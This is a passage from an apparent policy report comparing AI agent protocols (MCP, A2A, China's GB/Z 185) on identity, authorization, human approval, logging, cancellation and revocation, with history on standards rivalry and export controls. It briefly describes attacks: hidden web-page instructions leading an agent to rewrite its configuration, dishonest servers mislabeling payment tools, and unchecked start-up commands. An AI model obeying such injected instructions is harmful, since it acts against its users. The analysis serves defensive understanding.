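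Companies can use a protocol without having a say in what goes into it. No Chinese or European company employs any of MCP's eight senior maintainers, although the German company SAP was on A2A's steering committee at the time of the IBM merger. Chinese engineers may contribute more than membership lists show, because the lists leave out code and proposals. At the IETF, where nobody can buy a seat, Chinese engineers were a majority of the people who proposed the agentproto group. Chinese companies may be doing more of their design work there partly because they have a better chance of leading it.

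### The dispute over starting local servers

The best-documented safety decision about MCP is the response to OX Security's April 2026 report on unchecked start-up commands. When an MCP server runs on the user's own computer, the host application reads the command that starts it from a configuration file, so anyone who can alter that file can make the computer run a different command.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports more than ten serious vulnerabilities in products built with the kits. The researchers ran commands on six live services, and nine of eleven catalogues of MCP servers accepted their test entry. This is good evidence that developers had failed to protect their products. OX's larger numbers, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers, are a much weaker measure of the danger, because one developer can download a kit many times and an attacker still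 needs a way to change the configuration.

#### The proposed fix

OX suggested that the kits either allow only commands on an approved list or start only servers that have a manifest, a published file that describes how to launch the server. OX argued that either change would protect every product at once, without waiting for thousands of developers to write their own checks.

Anthropic declined. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that the only word Anthropic itself said on the record was "expected". In OX's account of the exchange, Anthropic also explained that the design is a secure default and that developers must check what they pass to it. MCP's maintainers later clarified in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* that a local server may run with the same privileges as the application that starts it, so a malicious one can already do whatever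 that application can. Anyone who wants to isolate the server has to do so outside the kit.

The manifest rule would also have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published a manifest and host applications could check it. If there were 10,000 such servers and each manifest took two hours to write, the work would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years for one person, which the industry could easily manage. Getting thousands of authors to do it at about the same time would be harder, because some have abandoned their servers and others don't follow MCP's announcements.

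#### Was the refusal reasonable?

Ben Hirschberg, a co-founder of the security company ARMO, defended the design in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (2026). Hirschberg accepts OX's research but points out that many common programming tools also run commands from configuration files, and that some ask for less permission than MCP applications do. Hirschberg thinks OX singled out MCP because Anthropic's name attracts attention.

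An approved list also has a technical weakness. An attacker who can choose which server starts could hide harmful code inside one that starts with an approved command. A manifest would have the same weakness unless somebody checked the server as well as the file.

These are good arguments against OX's particular fixes, but they don't justify leaving the kits as they were. Leaving the checks to each developer had already failed in the products OX tested. Hirschberg also explains that agents make the old design more dangerous, because programmers' tools assume that a person reads a configuration file before the computer acts on it. An agent can now change the file itself, perhaps because a web page it read contained hidden instructions.

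Hirschberg mentions an easier safeguard, already used by the tool direnv: the user approves a configuration file once, and the tool prompts them again if the file changes. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the official kits could warn users when their agent connects to an unverified server. Both measures could leave existing servers working, just as browsers warned users about unencrypted websites without blocking them.

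The MCP project has accepted a safeguard of this kind before. In July 2025, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed that an application offering one-click installation of a local server must first show the user the exact command and wait for approval. The project adopted the rule as a MUST. No server had to change, so only application makers had work to do, and two popular code editors, Visual Studio Code and Cursor, already asked for consent. The rule protects users less than a vetted manifest would, because people can approve a command they don't understand and the rule covers only installation.

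Both proposals would have made local servers safer, but MCP adopted only the one that didn't break existing implementations. That choice fits a concern about disrupting existing users much better than it fits rivalry between countries. It also fits an engineering judgement that the manifest rule would not work, and the public record isn't enough to tell these two explanations apart.

Anthropic answered OX even though the AAIF had owned MCP for four months. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic still maintained the official kits. By November 2026 the MCP project had a Security Interest Group that covered, among other subjects, how applications can verify the local servers they start (Model Context Protocol). Anyone can join, but the group passes its findings to other groups and the maintainers, who decide what to do with them.

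### OSI and the price of working code

Like MCP, the internet's core protocols, TCP/IP, spread before governments could agree on a standard. They beat Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), their government-backed rival. OSI's committees tried to write complete standards before anyone had built them, and the need to satisfy many national interests made the standards very complicated. IETF engineers expected proposals to come with working software. Universities were already using TCP/IP, and after the World Wide Web took off in 1993, replacing them was no longer realistic. The United States and Europe let their pro-OSI policies lapse.

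TCP/IP, the protocol that won, also had government support. The US Defense Department succeeded by funding it and, from January 1983, requiring it on the department's own network. A government today might likewise influence MCP more by buying products that use it than by writing an alternative. NIST's support for industry protocols is closer to that approach than to OSI.

Moving quickly made TCP/IP less secure. Its designers had a small community of researchers in mind and included no check on source addresses, a gap that New IP's sponsors later offered to close. In 1988 a student's self-copying program disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those on the internet. Engineers have been adding protections ever since. Hardly anyone used OSI, so there is no way to know whether it would have done better. One of its few lasting successes was X.509, a security standard that defines the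 format of the certificates websites now use for HTTPS. A committee whose protocol loses can still supply a useful part, and the IETF's work on audit records could become part of MCP or A2A in the same way.

### Company interests or national rivalry

Company interests explain most of what has happened to MCP and A2A so far. Competitors merged their protocols because they were losing customers by keeping them separate. The seat cap protects the founders' influence from American banks as much as from Huawei. The maintainers rejected a safeguard that would have broken existing servers and accepted one that was compatible with them. These decisions can all be explained without geopolitics, and Chinese companies are adopting A2A even though they could have waited for China's own protocol.

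But this record is a weak test of rivalry's effects. Governments have no vote at the AAIF, and Chinese companies have too few votes to block anything, so the US and China could hardly bargain over a safety feature there. If rivalry matters, it is more likely to affect the consortium from outside. China could make its identity codes compulsory, forcing MCP's maintainers to support them or lose users. The US government could act through the law, since all eight platinum members and the Linux Foundation are American. In October 2024 the developers of the Linux kernel, which the foundation also supports, removed about a dozen Russian maintainers to comply with sanctions. Similar sanctions against Huawei could end its membership regardless of the AAIF's charter.

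The public record also leaves out some private bargaining. MCP's maintainers must record their decisions and the supporting discussions where other maintainers can see them, and the AAIF lets anyone watch its Technical Committee's meetings (Agentic AI Foundation). But MCP's rules also allow private channels, and platinum members get private advisory sessions with the Linux Foundation. An outsider could follow a proposal on revocation from first draft to final vote without learning that two of the companies had agreed on the result beforehand.

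## The protocol texts compared on identity, approval, logging and revocation

Developers learn of private agreements about an agent protocol mainly through its published text. The current texts differ most on identity. MCP and A2A let any company with a web address identify its own agent, while under the Chinese documents the agent's maker must first go through a registration provider. The texts differ less on stopping an agent, because none guarantees that a user can.

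MCP's version of 28 July 2026 is its fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A2A is at version 1.0. More than 70 companies helped write China's GB/Z 185 series, which introduces the national Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP), according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's explanation of the series, *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026).

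Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications had already posted a similar design to the IETF in January. *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes six protocols covering the stages from agent registration to monitoring. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, and it is not part of the national series. But both designs give agents identity codes and divide interaction into peer-to-peer, group and hybrid modes. The draft is therefore a reasonable guide to how the national design might work, though not to what it requires.

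The table gives each feature's status, followed by who controls it. The column for GB/Z 185 follows the ministry's explanation.

| Feature | MCP | A2A | GB/Z 185 | Beijing draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Recommended; each application names itself | Card required, signature optional; each company | Registration and mutual checks; registration providers | Required; registration and certificate servers |
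| Limits on authority | Optional, but strict once adopted; the user and the login server | Optional; each agent's operator | Access control based on credentials; holder not specified | Not described |
| Human approval | Recommended; the user's application | Optional pause; the remote agent decides when to ask | Not mentioned | Not described |
| Logging | Recommended; each company | Task IDs required, records left to each company | Separate auditing standard planned | Six kinds of log; central storage |
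| Interruption | Optional; the server decides | Command included; the remote agent decides | Not mentioned | No cancel command |
| Revocation | Out of scope; the login server | Left to each operator | Suspension and revocation; registration providers | Revocation; registration servers |

### A web address or an identity code

Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), an application connecting to a server for the first time identifies itself with a web address. Suppose a travel assistant is connecting to a hotel group's MCP server. The address leads to a small file on the website of the assistant's maker, which lists the application's name and the places where login codes may be sent. The hotel group's login server fetches the file and checks that the address inside matches the one it came from and that the code would go to a listed place. It then shows the traveller the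 application's name and asks for consent.

This makes it harder to carry out the attack that Zhou and colleagues found on 115 servers, because an attacker can no longer register an arbitrary address under somebody else's name. But anyone can buy a similar domain and put the same name in the file. A login server may restrict access to domains it trusts, but doesn't have to. Files for desktop applications usually list an address on the user's own computer, so another program on that computer can still pose as the application. MCP also recommends that clients put a name and version in every request, but nobody verifies them. The security company Geordie AI also distinguishes the login, which MCP verifies, from the caller's claims, which it doesn't.

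specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the company that provides the agent, the login methods and the signature as optional on an A2A agent's card. A hotel agent can therefore conform to A2A without naming anyone responsible for it. The operators' guide *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that clients should verify a signature when there is one. An attacker who alters a signed card could avoid this check by deleting the signature, unless the traveller's assistant requires one.

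The Beijing draft sets out a longer procedure:

1. The agent's provider sends a description of the agent to a registration server.
2. Staff there review the request by hand and, if they approve it, issue an identity code.
3. The provider takes the code to a certificate server, which gets the agent's details from the registration server and checks them.
4. The provider proves that it controls its web domain, using the same kind of automated test that Let's Encrypt uses for websites.
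5. The certificate server issues a certificate.

Two agents then show each other their certificates before they work together. According to the ministry, under GB/Z 185 a registration provider verifies agents and issues them a code and credentials, and both sides must likewise prove their identity before any interaction.

This protects the traveller better than an unsigned A2A card, because if the hotel agent takes a deposit for a room that doesn't exist, somebody has already checked who provides the agent. But developers need permission and have to wait for it. About 70,000 potential MCP servers had appeared by February 2026. If a reviewer needed half an hour per agent, reviewing that many agents would take 35,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of one person's work. A large registration company could afford that, but a student with a weekend project might not wait for approval.

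In the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project started by Chinese developers, each agent publishes its public keys in a document on its own domain, and other agents use those keys to check its messages. The identifiers follow a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. A W3C community group discusses the protocol, but the reports such groups can publish are not W3C standards. On identity, ANP is closer to MCP than to GB/Z 185, so a protocol's country of origin doesn't determine whether it needs a register.

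### Who runs the registers

The ministry says that "identity registration service providers" allocate the codes centrally, but does not say who licenses these providers or whether they must be state bodies. Liu and colleagues expect several registration servers and let an agent's provider choose among them. Each server must be recognized "by consensus", for example through certification by a governing body, which could be an industry association or a ministry. The draft sets no grounds for revoking an agent's identity and provides no appeal.

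Registration has begun on a small scale. Organisers issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries at an event in Beijing, according to the state media report *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (roughly, "Identity cards for AI"; 蔡, 2026). If the government makes the codes compulsory as planned, whoever licenses the providers will have considerable power over which agents operate in China.

Both sides have to prove their identities, so a hotel in Barcelona would need a credential, Chinese or foreign, that an assistant in Shanghai accepts.

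*Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, requires every agent to register with its gateway, whether it requests work or performs it. A traveller's assistant would therefore have to register. With MCP or A2A, the assistant's maker can identify it by publishing a file, without asking anyone for approval.

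Governments still have some control over identities based on web addresses. A domain registry can suspend a name, and US courts have ordered the seizure of .com domains, which an American company administers. Either action would disable an MCP or ANP identity built on the domain. But a government has to act against a particular existing domain, whereas a registration provider can refuse an agent before it starts operating.

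### Permission is not approval

MCP relies on OAuth, the system behind most website buttons that let one service use an account on another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the process. When the assistant first calls the hotel group's server, the server rejects the request and directs the assistant to its login server. The assistant opens the login page in a browser, where the traveller logs in and agrees to certain permissions. The login server sends back a short-lived code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. It includes this token in every later request.

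A server that uses this system must reject tokens that were not issued for it, and must not pass the assistant's token on to another service. If the traveller has only allowed the assistant to view bookings and it tries to make one, the server should refuse and name the missing permission, so that the assistant can ask for it. The server should list all the permissions the request needs at once, so that the traveller doesn't face a series of prompts.

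However, MCP's authorization system is optional, and programs that run on the user's own computer are not supposed to use it. A permission is also much broader than approval of a particular action. If the traveller lets the assistant make bookings, the token could cover both an €80 room and an €8,000 suite, because MCP has no standard way to attach a spending limit to a permission. A hotel group can invent one, but other companies' software may not support it.

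The last check before a payment is the application's request for the user's approval, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) only recommends. MCP also recommends that the application show the user what it is about to send, so that a traveller, for example, could notice wrong dates. MCP requires applications to distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless they trust the server it comes from. Otherwise, a dishonest server could label a payment tool as harmless, and an application that approves harmless tools automatically could run it without asking the user.

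A recommendation about approval became a requirement in July 2026. A server may now ask the user a question only while it is processing a request from the user's application. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained the change as a way to ensure that every prompt results from something the user or the agent started. That should make unexpected requests for passwords or payments easier to recognise as fraud, although a hijacked agent could still trigger one.

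The ministry's explanation divides the Chinese system into five domains. The user's domain starts tasks and receives results, and the explanation doesn't mention approval in between. This is weak evidence that Chinese products lack approval steps, since an application can ask for approval even if the protocol doesn't require it, and Tencent's arrangement with phone makers already involves dual authorization. ANP handles approval more explicitly by letting a hotel mark its booking function as one that needs a person's authorization, so the requirement comes from the service and doesn't depend only on the traveller's application.

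### Whose records, and who can read them

MCP only recommends logging, and each company keeps its own records. In July 2026, the maintainers deprecated the protocol's built-in log messages, and a version without them could appear on 28 July 2027 at the earliest, according to Model Context Protocol. For remote servers, they recommend using OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of monitoring tools, instead. The same revision standardised the labels that let companies follow one request through several systems. This could make it easier for investigators to link records from the traveller's assistant and the hotel, if both companies keep them and agree to share them.

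Users also lose some visibility with the change, because the old messages went to their application, while OpenTelemetry data goes wherever the server's operator sends it. The loss is modest, since the old messages were mainly for debugging and never fully recorded what an agent did.

Intermediaries can see more than before. Each request to a remote server must now include its operation type and tool name outside the main message, so that a company's network equipment can route traffic without reading the rest. An employer could use this to record which tools its staff's agents use.

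Liu and colleagues propose much more extensive records. Each agent would write six kinds of log:

- Heartbeat logs show that the agent is still running, typically every 10 to 60 seconds.
- Metrics logs record its speed and use of computing resources.
- Access logs record every interaction with outside systems, including requests and responses.
- Message logs record what it sends and receives through shared queues.
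- Audit logs record security-related operations, with the operator, the target and the result. Records of payments can also go here.
- System logs describe the software and machines the agent runs on.

The agents write these logs locally, and a collection system sends them to central storage. Registration servers, discovery servers and other agents can use the information to check an agent's status or trace its actions. The draft calls for "controlled distribution" but has no rules on who controls it. The draft does not list users among the recipients or mention the police or other public authorities.

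One agent's heartbeats alone could add 8,640 log entries a day, but they reveal little about its user. Access logs are far more sensitive because they could show a traveller's requests to a clinic, a lawyer and a hotel one after another. Unlike a wiretap on one customer, central logs would collect everyone's records in advance, so a government would only need access to the storage. The logs would also be excellent evidence for a traveller cheated by a hotel, if the traveller could get them.

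None of the seven parts of GB/Z 185 covers monitoring, and SAC, China's standards agency, plans a separate standard on auditing. It is therefore too early to attribute the Beijing researchers' central storage to the Chinese government. The gateway in the draft by Sun and colleagues would collect less. It would have access to an agent's request and the list of possible partners, but the agent and its chosen partner would then exchange the details directly over an encrypted connection. The draft also has a field for a disguised or encrypted request.

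### Stopping a payment halfway

Suppose the couple's assistant asks a hotel agent for a refundable room in Barcelona. The hotel agent chooses a non-refundable one by mistake and starts to charge €800. The traveller notices and presses stop.

#### Through A2A and MCP

The assistant reached the hotel agent through A2A, and the hotel agent is using a payment company's server through MCP. Because the charge may take time, the server has returned a task with an ID instead of a result.

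The assistant sends A2A's cancel command to the hotel agent. The hotel agent has to send a separate cancel request to the payment server, because A2A doesn't govern calls the agent has made over MCP. A careless developer could build an agent that marks the hotel task as cancelled but leaves the payment running.

Even if the request to stop arrives, the payment server only has to acknowledge it under *Tasks*, the Model Context Protocol's rules for this kind of long job. The server decides whether and when to stop. This is partly realistic, since no protocol can recall money that a bank has already transferred. But a server that had time to stop could also ignore the request and still comply with the rules.

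Delegation also delays the stop command, and every additional agent makes a late arrival more likely. In an invented example, the payment server submits the charge to the bank 3 seconds after it starts, and the traveller presses stop after 2. The command takes 0.3 seconds to reach the hotel agent, which processes it for 0.5 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to pass it to the payment server. It arrives after 3.1 seconds, just too late. If the assistant had called the payment server directly, the command would have arrived after 2.3 seconds.

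The traveller also needs to know what happened to the money. Under Model Context Protocol (2025), the experimental task rules of November 2025, the server had to mark a task as cancelled before it answered a cancellation request, and the task kept that status even if the work finished anyway. The hotel agent could have seen "cancelled" while the €800 left the account. The server's duty is weaker on paper under the current rules, but such a task can now end as completed, so the reported status can be more accurate.

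An application must keep checking the task's status to benefit from this, but MCP allows it to stop tracking the task as soon as it has sent the cancel request. A2A has a similar gap: Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says that a client should expect no more updates after cancelling, if the agent supports cancellation. A well-made assistant would still request the task's final status and tell the traveller whether to call the bank.

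The new MCP rules also removed the command that lists outstanding tasks, because without sessions a server can't safely tell whose tasks to show. If the hotel agent crashes and loses the payment's ID, it has no standard way to find and cancel the task. The rules therefore recommend saving IDs.

An ordinary MCP call, without a task, has a different problem, which is that a traveller could pay twice if the connection breaks. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) requires a remote server to treat a closed connection as a cancellation. The server should then stop, but may carry on if the request cannot be cancelled. If the connection breaks by accident, the hotel agent has to send the payment again as a new request, even though the first charge may have gone through. Payment companies usually prevent double charges by giving each payment a reference and ignoring repeats. TinyFish quotes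 May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP does not directly enforce this protection. The July revision made the gap more important, because a server that needs a user's confirmation now gets it through a repeat of the original call.

Revocation would not save the €800 either. The traveller can ask the hotel group's login server to withdraw the assistant's token, which should block new bookings. But MCP does not specify how to withdraw a token, and a server that checks tokens without contacting the login server may accept a withdrawn one until it expires. The token for the payment server belongs to the hotel agent, so the traveller has no control over it.

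#### Through AIP

On the Chinese side, the assistant, the hotel agent and the payment agent would all have registered and checked one another's credentials before the charge began. The ministry's explanation of AIP does not describe how a user interrupts a task. The Beijing draft has messages for managing a task's state but no cancel command. It covers only the architecture, so a more detailed specification could add one. For now, the hotel agent's duty to obey a stop message is no clearer than it is under A2A.

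The registration provider can suspend the hotel agent's identity, so that other agents refuse to deal with it. Nobody has this power under MCP or A2A. Suspension would probably come too late to protect the €800, because agents check identities before they start work and the draft doesn't require them to disconnect when one of them loses its registration. The draft also doesn't describe how an agent finds out that another's certificate is no longer valid. A provider might reasonably refuse to suspend the hotel agent over one disputed room, because that would affect all its customers, including those whose bookings were correct.

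Suspension is better suited to an agent that keeps taking money by fraud. With MCP and A2A, each company would have to learn of the fraud and block the agent separately.

The dispute would also be easier to settle with the logs described in the Beijing draft. They could show when the traveller pressed stop, when the hotel agent received the message and when the payment went out. With MCP and A2A, the traveller would depend on records that three companies had chosen to keep.

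Since a stop command can fail under either set of protocols, approval before payment matters more than being able to interrupt it. A form showing that the room was non-refundable would have prevented the problem. Banks can also help by reserving the €800 first and transferring it only after a delay.

### What changed after governments became involved

MCP's authorization rules have changed in every version since the first, but the system has never become compulsory.

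| Version | Authorization | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None | |
| March 2025 | Optional | OAuth added, with open registration of applications |
| June 2025 | Optional | Tokens tied to one server |
| November 2025 | Optional | Registration by web address recommended |
| July 2026 | Optional | Check on who issued a login code; open registration deprecated |

The March authorization text (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and the June one (Model Context Protocol, 2025) introduce the system in the same words. The June version required applications to state which server a token was for, but many developers still leave this out, according to the software company WorkOS. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) proposed registration by web address in July 2025, and the project adopted it that November. The flaw that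 Zhou and colleagues found remains possible wherever applications fall back on open registration.

The July 2026 check addresses a different attack. An assistant may use dozens of login servers, and a dishonest one could trick it into handing over a code issued by an honest one. Login servers should now include their identity with each code, and the assistant must compare it with the identity it expected. If a server omits its identity and has never announced support for the check, the assistant continues with the login. The maintainers expect to make the identity compulsory in a later version. The gradual change avoids locking out existing servers, much as deprecation does for open registration.

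None of these changes looks like a response to China. MCP's maintainers locked the July version on 21 May, five weeks before SAC announced GB/Z 185. The Beijing draft was public by then, but MCP's changes include nothing from its registration or monitoring system. A2A's signatures also came before the Chinese series. American pressure is harder to rule out, because NIST had started asking about agent security and identity in early 2026. But the maintainers gave technical reasons for the changes, and Tabata notes that the authorization changes apply practices that OAuth users have known for years.

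Influence in the other direction is easier to find. The tool protocol in the Beijing draft has hosts, clients and servers with almost the same roles as in MCP. The ministry argues that MCP and A2A have not produced a consensus and do not fully meet the industry's needs. The Chinese texts add registration, identity codes and continuing management of each agent's identity. These additions are the clearest case of safety features appearing after a rival's text, and a government could readily use them.

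However, China has required websites hosted there to register with the authorities since 2005, so its officials might well have wanted a register of agents even if MCP had been developed in China. Rivalry explains the decision to write a separate national protocol better than it explains the register.

Drafts from China have also brought parts of the national design to the IETF. In May, a month before SAC's announcement, a draft by Sun and colleagues used two of the five domains in the ministry's explanation, under almost the same names. The IETF has adopted neither this draft nor the one from Beijing.

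### The same words for different powers

Describing all of these texts with the same few terms makes them look more alike than they are. In MCP, registration means that an application gives its details to one login server. In GB/Z 185, it means that a provider verifies an agent and gives it a code for use everywhere. Revocation can mean that a login server cancels a token, that a company stops trusting a signing key, or that a registration provider ends an agent's identity.

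Translation adds to the problem. Chinese has separate words for an owner closing a registration (*zhuxiao*) and an authority withdrawing one as a penalty (*diaoxiao*), and a translator might use "revocation" for either. The ministry's English explanation includes suspension and revocation but doesn't specify who may ask for them, so it could cover both a hotel that closes its own account and one that the authorities shut down. The English "shall" can also sound like a legal duty, although GB/Z 185 is only guidance.

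The texts are an even poorer guide to practice. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) points out that an MCP server that lets anyone connect still conforms to the specification, and Zhou and colleagues found many such servers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of China's registration providers. A researcher could try to register a fake AI travel agent with several of them and count how many approved it. If most did, the identity codes would give travellers little protection, though a government could still use them to switch agents off.

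## Forecasts of fragmentation and its effect on safety features

China's plan for compulsory identity codes makes it uncertain whether an agent in Shanghai and one in Barcelona will still work together in a few years. The forecasts describe roughly three futures.

| Future | What agents share | What differs by country |
|---|---|---|
| One common set | Nearly everything, including identity and logging | Ordinary law, such as consumer protection |
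| Common core | Message formats, tool calls and discovery | Identity codes, registers and compulsory records |
| Separate blocs | Little beyond the basic internet protocols | Nearly everything, with gateways to translate |

### Who expects what

People mostly warn of separate blocs to argue for a policy that would prevent them, and hardly anyone predicts them outright. In *Technology Standards as Foreign Policy* (Gorman, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a volume from the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic institute, Gautam Kamath warns of "incompatible technological islands" and wants the United States, the EU and Japan to set up a permanent body to align their positions. Shotaro Nagino goes further in the same volume and thinks these allies should prepare to refuse international standards that harm their economic security, and use their combined markets to establish de facto standards early.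 If China did the same, the result would be the incompatibility that Kamath warns of.

Nagino's main precedent is weak, because the allies that excluded Huawei from their 5G networks changed suppliers but kept the common standard. He argues that they in effect rejected a standard containing polar codes, an error-correcting method for which Huawei holds close to two thirds of the patents. But the equipment that replaced Huawei's, from companies such as Ericsson and Nokia, follows the same standard, including polar codes.

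The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute, expects a contest over a single global set of rules. Its *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026) presents NIST's programme as a way to shape agent standards in international bodies that Chinese entities "often dominate". Nagino cites figures showing that China held 763 ISO committee memberships by 2024, more than any other country. But each membership gives China only one voice on a committee, and ISO doesn't control MCP or A2A.

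SESEC, the European monitoring project, expects China to impose compulsory codes at home and submit proposals to ISO, IEC and the ITU. That looks most like a common core, since a government that wanted a closed national system would have little reason to promote it abroad. Chinese officials asked for much the same in July: mutual recognition of protocols and respect for each country's data laws. Kamath notes that China's 2021 standards plan aims to harmonise at least 85 percent of Chinese standards with international ones. China could meet that target by adopting foreign standards or by getting its own adopted abroad.

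Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, distinguish technical interoperability, where systems can connect, from regulatory interoperability, where countries' rules overlap enough for a company to comply in several of them. A common core would provide technical interoperability but only some regulatory interoperability. Their roadmap for standards bodies includes "sovereignty-compatible architectures", so they also expect national differences to last. Google's charitable arm paid for the work, and Google would benefit from fewer sets of rules.

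At the IETF session in July, the proponents from Nokia, China Mobile and Huawei warned of fragmentation if engineers did not agree on shared protocols. Grace Rachmany replied in the chat that people could also call it early experimentation. Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of carrying messages, joined by custom code. Connecting every pair of ten incompatible protocols would take 45 translators, but translating each to one shared format would take only ten. Companies created this kind of fragmentation without government involvement.

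### China's own 3G standard

China has tried a separate national standard before. A government institute developed TD-SCDMA, a third-generation (3G) mobile standard, partly from Siemens technology. According to Marukawa (2014), in *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars*, the government supported it with a fund of 700 million yuan and a generous share of the radio spectrum. It also made China Mobile, the largest operator, use TD-SCDMA, although the company preferred W-CDMA, the standard that Nokia, Ericsson and Japan's NTT DoCoMo had proposed. The government let no other 3G network open until TD-SCDMA was ready, so Chinese 3G service began in 2009, eight years after W-CDMA first went into commercial use.

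The delay probably affected security too. Unlike a 2G phone, a 3G phone checks that the network is genuine, which makes it harder to deceive with a fake base station. Chinese subscribers waited years longer than others for that check. Phones that could fall back to 2G remained exposed even then, so an earlier start would have helped only partly.

China Mobile's total investment reached an estimated 200 billion yuan, or about $32 billion at the time, according to Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014). The company would have had to build some 3G network anyway, so the extra cost of a national standard was smaller than this total. But customers were slow to join. At the end of 2012, China Mobile had 71 percent of China's 2G subscribers but only 38 percent of its 3G subscribers, according to Marukawa, partly because few handsets worked with TD-SCDMA. *TD-SCDMA, LTE-TDD,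 and China Mobile* (2021) describes the standard as a failure and attributes the failure to poor coordination among its suppliers.

Better chips then made the incompatibility much less important. By the start of 4G, China Mobile's customers could buy phones that worked with five standards. Marukawa argues that the intensity of a standards war depends on the size of the market and the cost of switching, and that this cost had become very low. TD-LTE, China's choice for 4G, was one of LTE's two modes, and manufacturers could support both in one phone, though Marukawa still counted it as a rival to LTE. For 5G, Chinese and Western companies wrote a single standard together in 3GPP.

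Like the five-standard phone, an agent can easily support several protocols, because adding one takes more software but no new chip. An assistant could use the Chinese protocols at home and A2A abroad, without a gateway. However, extra software cannot supply a compulsory identity code, because the code is a form of permission. If Marukawa is right about switching costs, differences in message format should fade, while differences in registration could last as long as the law remains in force. This makes the common core more likely than separate blocs.

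### What the Huawei restrictions did to joint work

The United States could also cause a split unintentionally. On 16 May 2019 it put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, which bars companies from sending them most American technology without a licence. Engineers exchange unpublished technology when they write standards, so US companies had to ask whether they could still sit on a committee with Huawei.

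US guidance on standards work with Huawei kept changing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain “Items” to Entities on the Entity List* (2022), the agency temporarily permitted work on 5G standards within a week of listing Huawei. It withdrew that permission in August, on the grounds that existing rules already allowed enough, and posted an advisory opinion that it later rescinded. Meanwhile, organisations were cautious about involving Huawei. The Wi-Fi Alliance temporarily restricted the company's participation, and the SD Association, which sets memory card standards, cut off its access to members-only information, according to CEO Update's *Tech group lifts ban on Chinese company Huawei*. The IEEE barred Huawei's staff from reviewing journal papers, then reinstated them once the government clarified the rules, according to the South China Morning Post's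 *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*.

In June 2020 the agency let companies share low-level technology with Huawei in standards organisations without a licence. But the exemption covered only Huawei and its affiliates, not the other Chinese companies on the list. In August 2021 Nokia stopped all technical work with the O-RAN Alliance, which writes specifications for mobile base stations, because three Chinese contributors were on the list (Telecompaper, *Nokia suspends work with O-RAN Alliance on US sanctions concerns*, 2021). Nokia is Finnish, so the effect reached beyond American companies. Nokia resumed work the next month, after the alliance made changes (TechRadar, *Nokia resumes work with the O-RAN Alliance*).

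The September 2022 rule extended the exemption to every company on the list, and from technology to software. CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* notes that it also added technology and software for cryptography. This addition suggests that the earlier rules had restricted security work the most. Six organisations or companies had told the agency that standards work can involve controlled encryption technology, and one argued that 5G needed information security from the outset. This evidence does not identify a particular protection that 5G lost because of those rules.

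The evidence of wider damage is also limited. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 22 relevant comments on the 2020 rule, 18 of them from associations and industry organisations, which had an interest in looser controls. Seventeen comments warned of reduced US participation and of fragmentation. One predicted that China would write "Chinese-first" standards and that the size of its market would force other countries to adopt them. The Bureau agreed that US companies had limited their participation, but published no count of missed meetings or withdrawn proposals. Despite the warnings of fragmentation, 5G remained a single standard throughout.

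The exemption should cover much of the work on agent protocols, since it applies when participants intend to publish the standard, and technology that is already published mostly falls outside the controls. But the 2022 text counts something as a standard only if compliance is not mandatory, so an American company that helped a listed Chinese company revise the identity codes after they became compulsory might have needed a licence. The people best able to make the codes work with foreign agents could then stay away for fear of breaking the law.

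### Signs from 2026

Chinese companies are not behaving as if they expect separate blocs. Alibaba is deploying MCP, and FDD reports that the company designs its latest products to work with Western agents. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that in October the AAIF, a mostly American consortium, announced that it had taken on Alibaba's OpenSandbox, a safety tool that gives agents an isolated place to run. The same month, Huawei and Qualcomm agreed to license each other's patents in 5G, AI and networking.

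An article about cooperation in People's Daily Online, a state media outlet, also reports that the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Like the bans on Huawei's 5G equipment, this order splits the market by supplier without changing the protocols.

Chinese proposals for gateways also make room for foreign protocols. *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft from China Telecom and three other Chinese organisations, has agents register with a gateway, which gives them identity codes. The agents can use MCP to reach outside tools. The draft also calls its link between agents "A2A", but the messages it describes open and close sessions, while those of the Linux Foundation's A2A manage tasks, so the two may not work together despite the shared name.

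The planned codes are the main sign in the other direction. They don't require a different message format, so Chinese companies can deploy MCP now even if they have to register their agents later.

### One booking across the border

Suppose a traveller in Shanghai asks an assistant to book a refundable room in Barcelona for up to €800, and to get approval before paying. The assistant has a Chinese identity code and certificate. The hotel's agent uses A2A and charges the guest through a payment company's MCP server. A gateway translates between the two sides. Nobody seems to have published rules for this translation, so the problems below are inferred from each side's protocol documents.

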